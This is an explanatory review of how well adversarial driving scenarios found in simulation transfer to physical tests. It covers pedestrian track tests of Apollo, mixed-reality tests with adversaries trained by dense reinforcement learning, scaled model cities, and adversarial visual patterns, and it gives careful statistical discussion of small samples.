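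A run could be unsafe without ending in a crash. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper and 0.95 metres from each side, so a pedestrian two metres from the centre is in contact with the car if she is directly in front of it, but about a metre clear if she is beside it. This explains how the pedestrian in the third run of F2 could be 1.58 metres from the centre without contact, when the distance in the collision was 2.06 metres. *COLA* (2023), a later study of delays in driving software, misreports the result as 62% of unsafe simulated behaviours leading to real crashes, when only one of the eight runs (12.5%) ended in a crash.

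### How much 23 runs can show

Five out of eight is a small sample. An exact 95% interval for the underlying rate has a lower limit $p_L$, at which five or more unsafe runs would occur only 2.5% of the time, and an upper limit $p_U$, at which five or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{8-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{8}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{8-k} = 0.025$$

The result is compatible with anywhere from 24.5% to 91.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation also being unsafe on the track. For the cases that were safe in simulation, the same method gives an unsafe rate between 0.2% and 32%.

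The two groups differ more clearly from each other. Six of the 23 runs were unsafe. If the simulator's verdicts were unrelated to the track results, any six runs would be equally likely to be the unsafe ones. Fisher's exact test counts how many of those choices place at least five among the eight runs of F1 and F2:

$$p = \frac{\binom{8}{5}\binom{15}{1}+\binom{8}{6}}{\binom{23}{6}} = \frac{868}{100{,}947} \approx 0.0086$$

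A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, if all the runs were independent.

Runs of the same case are not independent, because they share the pedestrian's timing and path. The four runs of F1, for example, are four observations of one encounter. A stricter test counts cases instead of runs. Both unsafe cases and one of the five safe cases produced at least one unsafe run. Fisher's test on these counts gives $p = 5/35$, or 0.14, which is weak evidence.

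Counting cases that way ignores the difference between one unsafe run and three. F1 and F2, the two cases the simulator judged unsafe, had the highest shares of unsafe runs on the track among the seven cases, at 50% and 75%. If the simulator's verdicts were unrelated to the track results, the probability of those two cases ranking highest would be 1 in 21, or 0.048. This calculation ignores the unequal numbers of runs, but it is probably the fairest of the three. It suggests that the simulator's verdicts were related to the track results, though with so few cases the evidence is not strong.

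Repeating F1 another hundred times would give a more precise rate for F1 but little information about other cases. To estimate the average rate to within ten percentage points, the researchers would have needed about 90 different unsafe cases with one run each. At 10 to 15 minutes a run, that is 15 to 23 hours of driving, plus setup time.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that passes in simulation can create false confidence. At GoMentum, about 1 in 15 cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track. Suppose a tester ran 1,000 of the randomly sampled cases on the track, with the rates found at GoMentum. About 20 cases would be unsafe in simulation and 980 safe. The 20 would produce 12 or 13 unsafe track runs, and the 980 would produce about 65. Most of the unsafe runs would then come from cases that had passed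 in simulation, even though each of those was much less likely to fail.

The real figure could be far lower than 65. Ten of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation came from M1 to M3, which the researchers chose because they were close to unsafe cases, and the only violation occurred in one of those ten. S1 and S2 produced no violations in five runs, although one run of S1 came within 30 centimetres of the threshold. Estimating how many failures the simulator misses would require a random sample of the cases that passed in simulation.

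None of these cases came from a learned adversary, or from a search that kept making the pedestrian more dangerous. Optimisation can steer an adversary towards errors in the simulator, since a crash caused by such an error earns as much reward as a realistic one, while random sampling does not favour these errors. Fremont and colleagues also took F1 and F2 from the main cluster of unsafe cases, so small errors in staging were less likely to remove the danger. The transfer rate could well be lower for optimised cut-ins that only just cause a crash.

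### Measuring the gap

Some differences between simulation and track were large. M2's minimum distance was 4.78 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres across five track runs. A manual start cannot explain that range directly, because a pedestrian who starts a second late is only one metre out of place. It could do so indirectly if a small change in her timing made Apollo yield instead of going first.

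To separate staging errors from other causes of mismatch, the researchers extracted the pedestrian's actual start delay, walking distance and hesitation from four track runs with accurate position logs. They then simulated each run five times with those values. If errors in the pedestrian's timing had been the only cause, these resimulations would have matched the track runs.

They compared the car's motion using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths:

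$$d(x,y) = \inf_r \max\left(\sup_t |r(t)-t|,\ \sup_t \lVert x(t)-y(r(t))\rVert\right)$$

Here $x(t)$ and $y(t)$ are the two cars' positions, and $r$ is a retiming that may speed up or slow down one of the paths to match the other. For each retiming, the formula takes the largest shift in seconds or the largest remaining gap in metres, whichever number is greater. The distance is the lowest of these values across all retimings. For example, the distance is 1 if two paths differ by one metre at a single point, or if one path is a copy of the other delayed by one second.

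| Track run | Track to resimulation | Between resimulations |
|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 |
| F1, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 |

The second label is probably a misprint, since there was no case S3.

The distances between track and resimulation are 1.5 to 5 times those between repeated simulations, so nondeterminism in Apollo or its link to the simulator explains only part of the gap. Manual triggering cannot explain much of the rest, because the resimulations used the pedestrian's measured timing. Fremont and colleagues found two other differences. Apollo would not start from the real car's position in the simulator, so they had to shift the starting position slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. They list simulated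 sensor data and different computer hardware as further possible causes.

A distance of five is large compared with a safety threshold of 2.5 metres, and the researchers conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. But a large distance did not always mean a different verdict. The collision in F1 had the largest distance of the four, and the car was also unsafe in the original simulation. The third run of F1 followed its resimulation much more closely but was safe on the track. The researchers do not report how many resimulations were unsafe, so it is unclear whether the correct pedestrian timing was enough to reproduce each verdict.

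### Whether the same failure happened again

A test can fail both in simulation and on the track, but for different reasons. Fremont and colleagues replayed the logs from the six unsafe track runs in Apollo's visualisation tool and suggested a cause for each.

| Run | Suspected fault | Car's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| F1, run 1 (collision) | Perception | Failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second |
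| F1, run 2 | Planning | Alternated between yielding and going first |
| F2, run 1 | Prediction | Expected the pedestrian to walk around the car |
| F2, run 3 | Planning | Alternated between yielding and going first |
| F2, run 4 | Planning | Alternated between yielding and going first |
| M3, run 1 | Planning | Alternated between yielding and going first |

The two unsafe runs of test case F1 had different suspected causes. If a single fault made F1 unsafe in simulation, at most one of these runs can have repeated it. The researchers give no causes for the simulated failures, so we can't tell which run, if either, did.

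The transfer rate could change considerably depending on what caused the simulated failures. If both were planning faults, three of the eight track runs reproduced the dangerous outcome and its cause. If both were perception faults, or both were prediction faults, only one run did. The 62.5% therefore measures how often danger recurred, and the rate for a particular fault was lower.

This matters to a developer who wants to repair the car. Suppose the simulated failures came from the planner's indecision, and the developer makes the car wait whenever a pedestrian stops in the road. The three planning failures in F1 and F2 might disappear, but the car could still hit a pedestrian it does not detect. The track test would have confirmed the danger and revealed a detection fault that the simulation had not.

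Four of the six unsafe runs involved indecision in planning, including the one in M3, which had passed in simulation. This pattern suggests, more strongly than any single repeated case, that Apollo 3.5 had a general weakness in handling hesitating pedestrians. As in Borg and colleagues' pedestrian tests, the kind of situation that caused problems carried over from simulation to the track more reliably than the exact parameters did.

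To test a suspected cause such as faulty perception, a developer could replace Apollo's detections with the dummy's measured position and replay the log. If Apollo now waits, perception was probably at fault. The replay is informative only until Apollo acts differently, because after that the recorded data no longer match where the car would be.

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that such substitutions are possible in systems with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Many end-to-end networks lack separate modules, but a tester could still compare when the simulated and real cars first slow, when they release the brakes and how they respond if the pedestrian starts slightly earlier. If both cars respond alike to several such changes, it becomes more plausible that their failures share a cause.

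### Track tests since 2023

Few studies provide the data for such a comparison. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found only 34 that reported safety outcomes, such as collisions or near misses. Only nine of those 34 are also listed as using a full-size vehicle. The review calls for datasets that pair simulated and physical runs, report all four combinations of pass and fail, and separate borderline cases from routine ones.

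Hungar, Temme and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Simulation Validation*, ran the same automated driving software in a research car on a proving ground and in a simulator. They tested ordinary traffic situations, not adversarial ones. A second automated car provided the traffic, and a timed trigger synchronised the two cars. The researchers then replayed the second car's logged path in the simulator, so both tests included any staging errors.

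In their left-turn example, another car approached from the right, but the gap was large enough for the research car to turn first. It did so both in simulation and on the track, following nearly the same path, and the difference in speed stayed within an illustrative limit of 1 m/s. The sensor detections differed, however, and the researchers note that their LiDAR model produced fewer false objects than appear in real data.

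This comparison covers decisions as well as outcomes, which the GoMentum study could not do for its simulated failures. But a large gap makes the decision easy. A speed error of 1 m/s lasting four seconds shifts a car's position by four metres, which in a tighter gap could determine whether turning first is safe. Agreement in easy situations is therefore weak evidence that a simulator will predict failures.

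In 2026, Liu, Guo and colleagues did test adversarial scenarios on a closed road, in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their method, SCENGE, gives a language model a description of ordinary traffic, along with traffic rules and common types of crash. The model writes a description of a dangerous road user, which a program turns into a scenario in CARLA. An optimiser then alters the paths of four background vehicles so that they crowd the ego vehicle and block its view.

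In simulation, the scenarios made three driving policies trained by reinforcement learning collide in 82.0% of runs on average. The reported improvement of 31.96 percentage points is over the mean of five earlier methods. The best of these, ChatScene, reached 75.1%, 6.9 points lower.

They also tried the scenarios on LMDrive, a driving policy built on a large vision-language model. Its driving score fell from 87.7 on routes without adversaries to 80.4 on the full scenarios. This suggests that some of the difficulty carries over to a very different policy, but the score combines route completion with infraction penalties, so it does not show how many extra collisions occurred. The researchers also claim that their scenarios transfer to another simulator, MetaDrive, but have published no results from it.

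The physical test recreated two scenarios on a closed road, with 15 runs of each. In one, a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs (73.3%). In the other, a scooter accelerated towards the vehicle as it turned left across traffic, and the vehicle failed to change its path in 9 of 15 runs (60%). The exact 95% intervals are 45% to 92% and 32% to 84%, and they apply only to repeats of these two staged encounters.

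The test design does not support Liu and colleagues' claim to have definitive evidence that their scenarios identify physical risks and not just errors in simulation. They do not name the vehicle or its driving software, and they report no simulated runs of that software, so the driving policy may have changed between simulation and track along with the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings. The track layout was also only similar to the generated one. They also do not describe the trigger, say how late a reaction had to be to count as a failure, or report how many runs would have ended in a collision.

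The test also lacks control runs of the same vehicle past an ordinary pedestrian and an ordinary scooter at the same limited speed. Without them, we can't tell whether SCENGE found something unusually difficult or this vehicle reacted late to most pedestrians and scooters. The safety limits on speed probably made the scenarios easier, so the failures are a serious concern for that vehicle, but they are much weaker evidence that a behaviour found in simulation caused the same failure on the road.

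## Real vehicles facing simulated or scaled-down traffic

In a mixed-reality test, a real vehicle drives on a real track, but some or all of the traffic it perceives is simulated. Colliding with simulated traffic damages nothing, so the adversary can drive at motorway speed, react throughout the run and coordinate with other adversaries. A soft dummy, by contrast, can go no faster than its platform, and someone has to start it at the right moment. However, the tester usually gives up realistic sensing, and a simulated adversary doesn't have to obey the physics of a real car.

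In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ hybrid against simulated background vehicles that they had trained to cause crashes (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system.

### How the loop works

The virtual traffic ran in the SUMO simulator, on a digital copy of the test track. Roadside radio units connected it to the car, and each cycle worked as follows:

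1. The car measures its position by satellite and broadcasts it.
2. A roadside unit forwards the message to the simulator, which moves a copy of the car to the same place on its map.
3. The adversary chooses its next manoeuvre from the positions and speeds of the copy and the vehicles around it, and the simulator moves all the virtual traffic.
4. The roadside unit broadcasts the new positions of the virtual vehicles to the car.
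5. Autoware treats those positions as vehicles it has detected, plans a path and sends commands to the real steering, throttle and brakes.

A crash happens only in the simulator, when the real car's simulated copy touches a virtual vehicle. Nothing hits the real car, so Feng and colleagues judged how severe the crash would have been from the difference in speed at contact.

The tyres, brakes and on-board computers are real, so the test includes delays and limits that a vehicle dynamics model can only approximate. The researchers also drew virtual vehicles into the front camera's images, but Autoware got its information about other vehicles from the radio messages, so a detection failure like the one suspected in the GoMentum collision could not have occurred.

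| | Full simulation | Mixed-reality test | Soft dummy on a track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's dynamics | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Computing delay and control | Simulated or left out | Real | Real |
| Detection of the adversary | Simulated or left out | Usually simulated or left out | Real |
| Adversary's motion | Simulated | Simulated | Real, but limited by the equipment |

Mixed reality is therefore a useful intermediate step. If a tester uses the same adversary and supplies exact positions in both full simulation and mixed reality, the two tests differ only in the ego vehicle's body, its computers and the radio link. A crash that disappears in mixed reality then probably came from an error in the simulated car. In the GoMentum study, sensing and staging changed along with the car, so the researchers could not isolate the cause this way.

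The radio link can alter a result. It added an average delay of 33 milliseconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 0.66 metres. The simulator updated the virtual vehicles every 100 milliseconds, so with both delays combined, the adversary could be acting on a position 2.7 metres out of date. This hardly matters if the cars collide squarely, but it could determine whether they touch when they pass very close to each other. A tester can check the narrowest cases afterwards by matching the two vehicles' logged positions by time.

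The adversary's physics are a larger concern. Feng and colleagues assumed that a background vehicle completes a lane change in one second. Like the one-second cut-in in the earlier example, this takes more grip than ordinary road tyres have. If the same assumption applied on the track, some virtual cut-ins gave the Lincoln less time to react than any real cut-in could, and testing with real brakes would not reveal the error.

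### Training only on dangerous moments

The method builds on *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which left most simulated traffic natural and made only occasional adversarial changes. Feng and colleagues chose those changes using surrogates based on the Intelligent Driver Model. According to the 2023 paper, the earlier method relied on hand-made rules, which limited how long and complex a drive could be. The newer method replaces those rules with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

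Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because crashes are so rare. In the basic simulated test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the ego vehicle crashed about once in 6.3 million drives through natural traffic. An adversary would learn nothing from almost all of these drives, and random variation from the uneventful steps would obscure the little it could learn from the rest.

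Dense reinforcement learning removes those steps from the training data. A situation $s$ is uncritical if none of the adversary's actions can change the expected outcome, so that $q(s,a) = v(s)$ for every action $a$. Here $q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$, and $v(s)$ is the average over all the actions the adversary might take. The training algorithm estimates how to adjust the adversary's policy $\pi$ from

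$$\hat{q}(s,a)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is critical}]$$

The last factor is 1 in critical situations and 0 in all others. Leaving out the uncritical ones doesn't bias the estimate, because their contributions average to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, v(s)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = v(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

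They do add noise, so removing them makes learning easier. Nobody knows the exact values of $q$ and $v$ in practice, so Feng and colleagues kept the situations in which a cautious estimate gave some chance of a crash within about a second. One example, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan test facility that hosted some of the track tests, is another driver running a red light.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained two adversaries with the same algorithm, one on all the data and one on the critical moments only. Each adversary controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the ego vehicle. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of 33 actions for each vehicle: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. Its only reward was 20 points when the ego vehicle crashed. The adversary trained on critical moments learned to cause crashes, even though 99.3% of the steps had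 been discarded, while the one trained on all the data made no progress.

In one learned attack, a car ahead on the right cut in and forced the ego vehicle to brake. This created an opening for a car behind on the right, which changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and caused the crash. The adversary's actions in the 28 steps between these manoeuvres did not matter. Removing those steps connects the first manoeuvre directly to the second, so the reward for the crash reaches both.

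The researchers also say discarding 99.3% of the steps should cut the variance of the training signal by about the same percentage. They assume that critical and uncritical steps contribute equally noisy estimates. They argue this is true early in training, when the network's values are still random, but it need not hold later.

### From forced crashes to a crash rate

An adversary that crashes into the ego vehicle as often as possible can reveal faults, but not how often they would cause a crash in ordinary traffic. To estimate that frequency, Feng and colleagues trained a more restrained adversary. At any moment, all but one of the background vehicles follow a model of natural driving. The method uses a separate danger measure to select the remaining vehicle and a risky manoeuvre for it, and the trained network sets only the probability that the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre.

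Each drive then receives an importance weight, which corrects for how much more often the adversary causes such events than natural drivers do:

$$W(x) = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}, \qquad \text{estimated crash rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]\,W(x_i)$$

Here $x$ is a complete drive, $u_k$ is what the background vehicles do at step $k$, and $s_k$ is the situation at that step. $P$ is the probability of that behaviour in natural traffic, and $q$ is its probability in the test.

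Suppose each drive has one opportunity for a cut-in, which a natural driver takes with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the adversary with a probability of 1 in 2. A drive with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 1,000 drives include 500 cut-ins and 50 of these end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one per 100,000 drives. Multiplying the natural cut-in probability of 1 in 10,000 by the 1 in 10 chance that a cut-in ends in a crash gives the same rate.

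The adversary's reward is based on the same weights. It penalises crashes with large weights, which are fairly common in natural traffic but rare in the test, because a single one can change the estimate substantially. Training therefore leads the adversary to produce plausible crashes often, and it gains little from manoeuvres that natural drivers almost never make.

In the basic simulation, the ego vehicle crashed in about one in 310 drives with the adversary, and each crash counted on average as about one twenty-thousandth of a natural crash. The researchers needed about 91,000 drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. To check the method, they also simulated about 234 million natural drives. At the published rate, those contained about 37 crashes, enough for a rough check of the overall rate but too few to give much information about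 each type of crash.

When tested on a second driving policy without retraining, the adversary still needed roughly a thousand times fewer drives than natural traffic, compared with 2,100 times fewer for the first policy. This is evidence of transfer between policies, although it measures drives saved rather than extra collisions caused by the adversary. The two policies may also have had different natural crash rates, which would affect the comparison.

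With weighting, poor transfer means the tester needs more drives to reach the same precision, because an adversary poorly suited to the new policy causes few crashes. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the adversary leaves some chance of every crash that could happen in natural traffic.

A single short test can still give a badly wrong crash rate. Suppose the new policy brakes late for cars that merge from a slip road, and the danger measure doesn't pick out those merges. They will be no more common in the test than in natural traffic, so a few hundred drives will probably include no such crash, which makes the estimated rate too low. The margin of error may also look reassuringly small, because it is calculated from the crashes that did happen.

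Feng and colleagues encountered a related problem in training. When the adversary learned from data gathered with its own current behaviour, it could never discover a dangerous action, so the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. The team solved this by gathering the data with a fixed policy that made the risky manoeuvre 1% of the time. This protects against gaps in the actions tried during training, but not against dangers that the measure does not capture.

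### The track tests at ACM and Mcity

The Lincoln drove on a four-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility (ACM) in Michigan and on Mcity's urban track. Feng and colleagues trained an adversary in a digital copy of each. They describe no further training against the physical car, so the learned behaviour appears to have moved from simulation to the track unchanged.

The crash-rate estimate reached the 30% precision target after about 156 drives at ACM and 117 at Mcity. With natural traffic, it would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million drives respectively, more than 100,000 times as many.

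The main text doesn't say how many of the drives ended in a crash, but the precision gives a minimum. The stated margin of error is 30% at 90% confidence, which requires

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.645}{0.3}\right)^2 \frac{1-p}{p} \approx 30\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of drives with a crash and $n$ is the number of drives. The two sides are equal only if every crash has the same weight, and unequal weights require more crashes. At ACM, $p$ must be at least 16%, or about 25 crashes in 156 drives. At Mcity it must be at least 20%, or about 24 in 117.

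The adversary was therefore effective against a real car. The estimated crash rate in natural traffic was about one per million drives, so the adversary caused almost all of these crashes. Calculating a transfer ratio would also require the crash rate with an adversary trained for the physical car, which the researchers did not measure. The main text also does not compare the Lincoln's crashes with those of a simulated Lincoln running the same software, so we can't tell whether using a real vehicle made crashes more or less likely.

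Much of the apparent gain in speed probably came from simpler traffic. With the full model of natural driving, a simulated four-kilometre drive on a three-lane highway needed about 4,500 tests, 29 times as many as at ACM. The researchers judged thousands of track drives too much work for an academic group, so they replaced the full model with randomised versions of the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing rule. The estimates therefore describe how often this car would crash in that simplified traffic, and are not comparable with the paper's figure for human drivers, 1.9 crashes per million miles.

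The importance weights can't correct errors in the traffic model either. If natural and adversarial drivers both take one second to change lanes in the model, the weights adjust the frequency of lane changes but not their duration. A tester could rerun the logged crashes with slower lane changes and see which crashes still happen.

The track results do not separate avoidable collisions from those that no driver could have prevented. The weighted rate counts both, in proportion to how often they would occur in the simulated traffic. This is reasonable for estimating total risk, but a developer looking for faults would also need to run a reference driver through each encounter to see which collisions were avoidable. That should take much less work than the track test, because the simulator already records what every vehicle did.

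More groups may now be able to run such tests. A $5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation helped turn Mcity into a cloud-based facility that outside researchers can access more easily, according to the foundation's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*. If several groups ran their own driving systems against the same fixed adversary there, they could measure transfer between policies in real cars. They would need to publish unweighted crash counts, because two policies can have similar weighted rates for different reasons.

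### Small cars on model roads

Small robot cars make physical tests cheap enough to repeat often. *Multi-Vehicle Mixed Reality Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Multi-Lane Driving* (Mitchell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) used mixed reality to let a driving policy learn from collisions with virtual objects. In one arrangement, a real robot shared a multi-lane track with twelve virtual ones, and its collisions fell significantly after a few runs. The driving policy was learning, but the other vehicles had not been trained to defeat it, so the result is better evidence about repairing a policy than about whether adversarial behaviour transfers.

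Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) trained with an adversary in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, but used it only in simulation. They taught a policy to control two cars, each leading a line of vehicles into a roundabout, so that the lines would merge with less delay. The adversary was a second network rather than a road user. It slightly altered the policy's observations, commands or both, and the adversary's reward was the negative of the policy's.

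The researchers then ran the trained policy, without further training, in the University of Delaware's 1:25-scale model city. For comparison, they tested policies trained with random noise or with no disturbance, and cars that all followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

| Training | Trials | Mean travel time (s) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model, no training | 47 | 23.6 | 0 |
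| No disturbance | 32 | 22.8 | 0 |
| Random noise in observations | 18 | 23.0 | 0 |
| Random noise in commands | 37 | 23.1 | 0 |
| Random noise in both | 26 | 25.8 | 0 |
| Adversary alters observations | 26 | 21.4 | 10 |
| Adversary alters commands | 23 | 22.1 | 0 |
| Adversary alters both | 29 | 22.1 | 0 |

Adversarial training produced the three fastest policies, but the fastest was the only one that crashed. Chalaki and colleagues report that it accelerated especially quickly, which led to collisions between the two controlled cars. The reward they describe penalises delay, stopping, jerky driving and speeding, but has no separate penalty for a collision. The adversary was therefore trained to disrupt traffic flow, and resistance to that disruption did not guarantee safety. The paper gives no crash counts from the simulator, so it is unclear whether the move to physical cars caused the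 crashes or revealed a fault the policy already had.

Scale also changes which failures can occur. In the simulation, the cars could brake at up to 3 m/s². If distances shrink by a factor of 25 and time stays the same, the model car only has to brake at 0.12 m/s². Its tyres grip about as well relative to its weight as a full-size car's, so it uses little more than 1% of its grip, compared with about a third for a full-size car braking at 3 m/s² on a dry road. A cut-in that would make a full-size car skid therefore wouldn't make the model skid.

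Delays don't shrink in the same way, so a message that arrives 0.1 seconds late is just as late in a model city. A positioning error of one centimetre there is equivalent to 25 centimetres on a full-size road. Positioning precision was less of a concern in Delaware than it would be elsewhere, because a motion-capture system tracked every car and a central computer supplied the policy with positions. As in the Lincoln tests, this meant that detecting other vehicles was not part of the test. Such a city is better suited to finding faults in timing and coordination than in perception or emergency braking.

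Small cars can safely hit one another, so a scaled-down test could also run a learned adversary on a physical car and repeat the same encounter dozens of times. This would show, as virtual traffic cannot, whether the adversary still causes avoidable collisions when its own car has delays and steering errors. If it does, its behaviour cannot depend on perfectly simulated motion.

### Adversarial objects from a neural rendering

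An adversarial object attacks the policy's camera input instead of its response to traffic. In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) photographed a scene and trained a neural network to reproduce it from any viewpoint. They then added objects and adjusted their colours to push a camera-based policy off its path. When they moved the objects from the neural rendering into CARLA, the extra deviation was 28% to 45% of what it had been in the rendering, depending on the route. For the physical test, they used a small radio-controlled car on an indoor track and transferred only a flat coloured pattern. When they inserted the pattern digitally into the live camera images, so that it did not pass through the lens, the car's total deviation rose from 48 to an average of 248. When they displayed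 it on a real monitor beside the track, the average was 76, with a standard deviation of 48 across five attacks, compared with 47 for random patterns. The car sometimes left the track, but a difference that small could be due to chance. They did not test whether any vehicle's adversarial behaviour transfers to the physical world.
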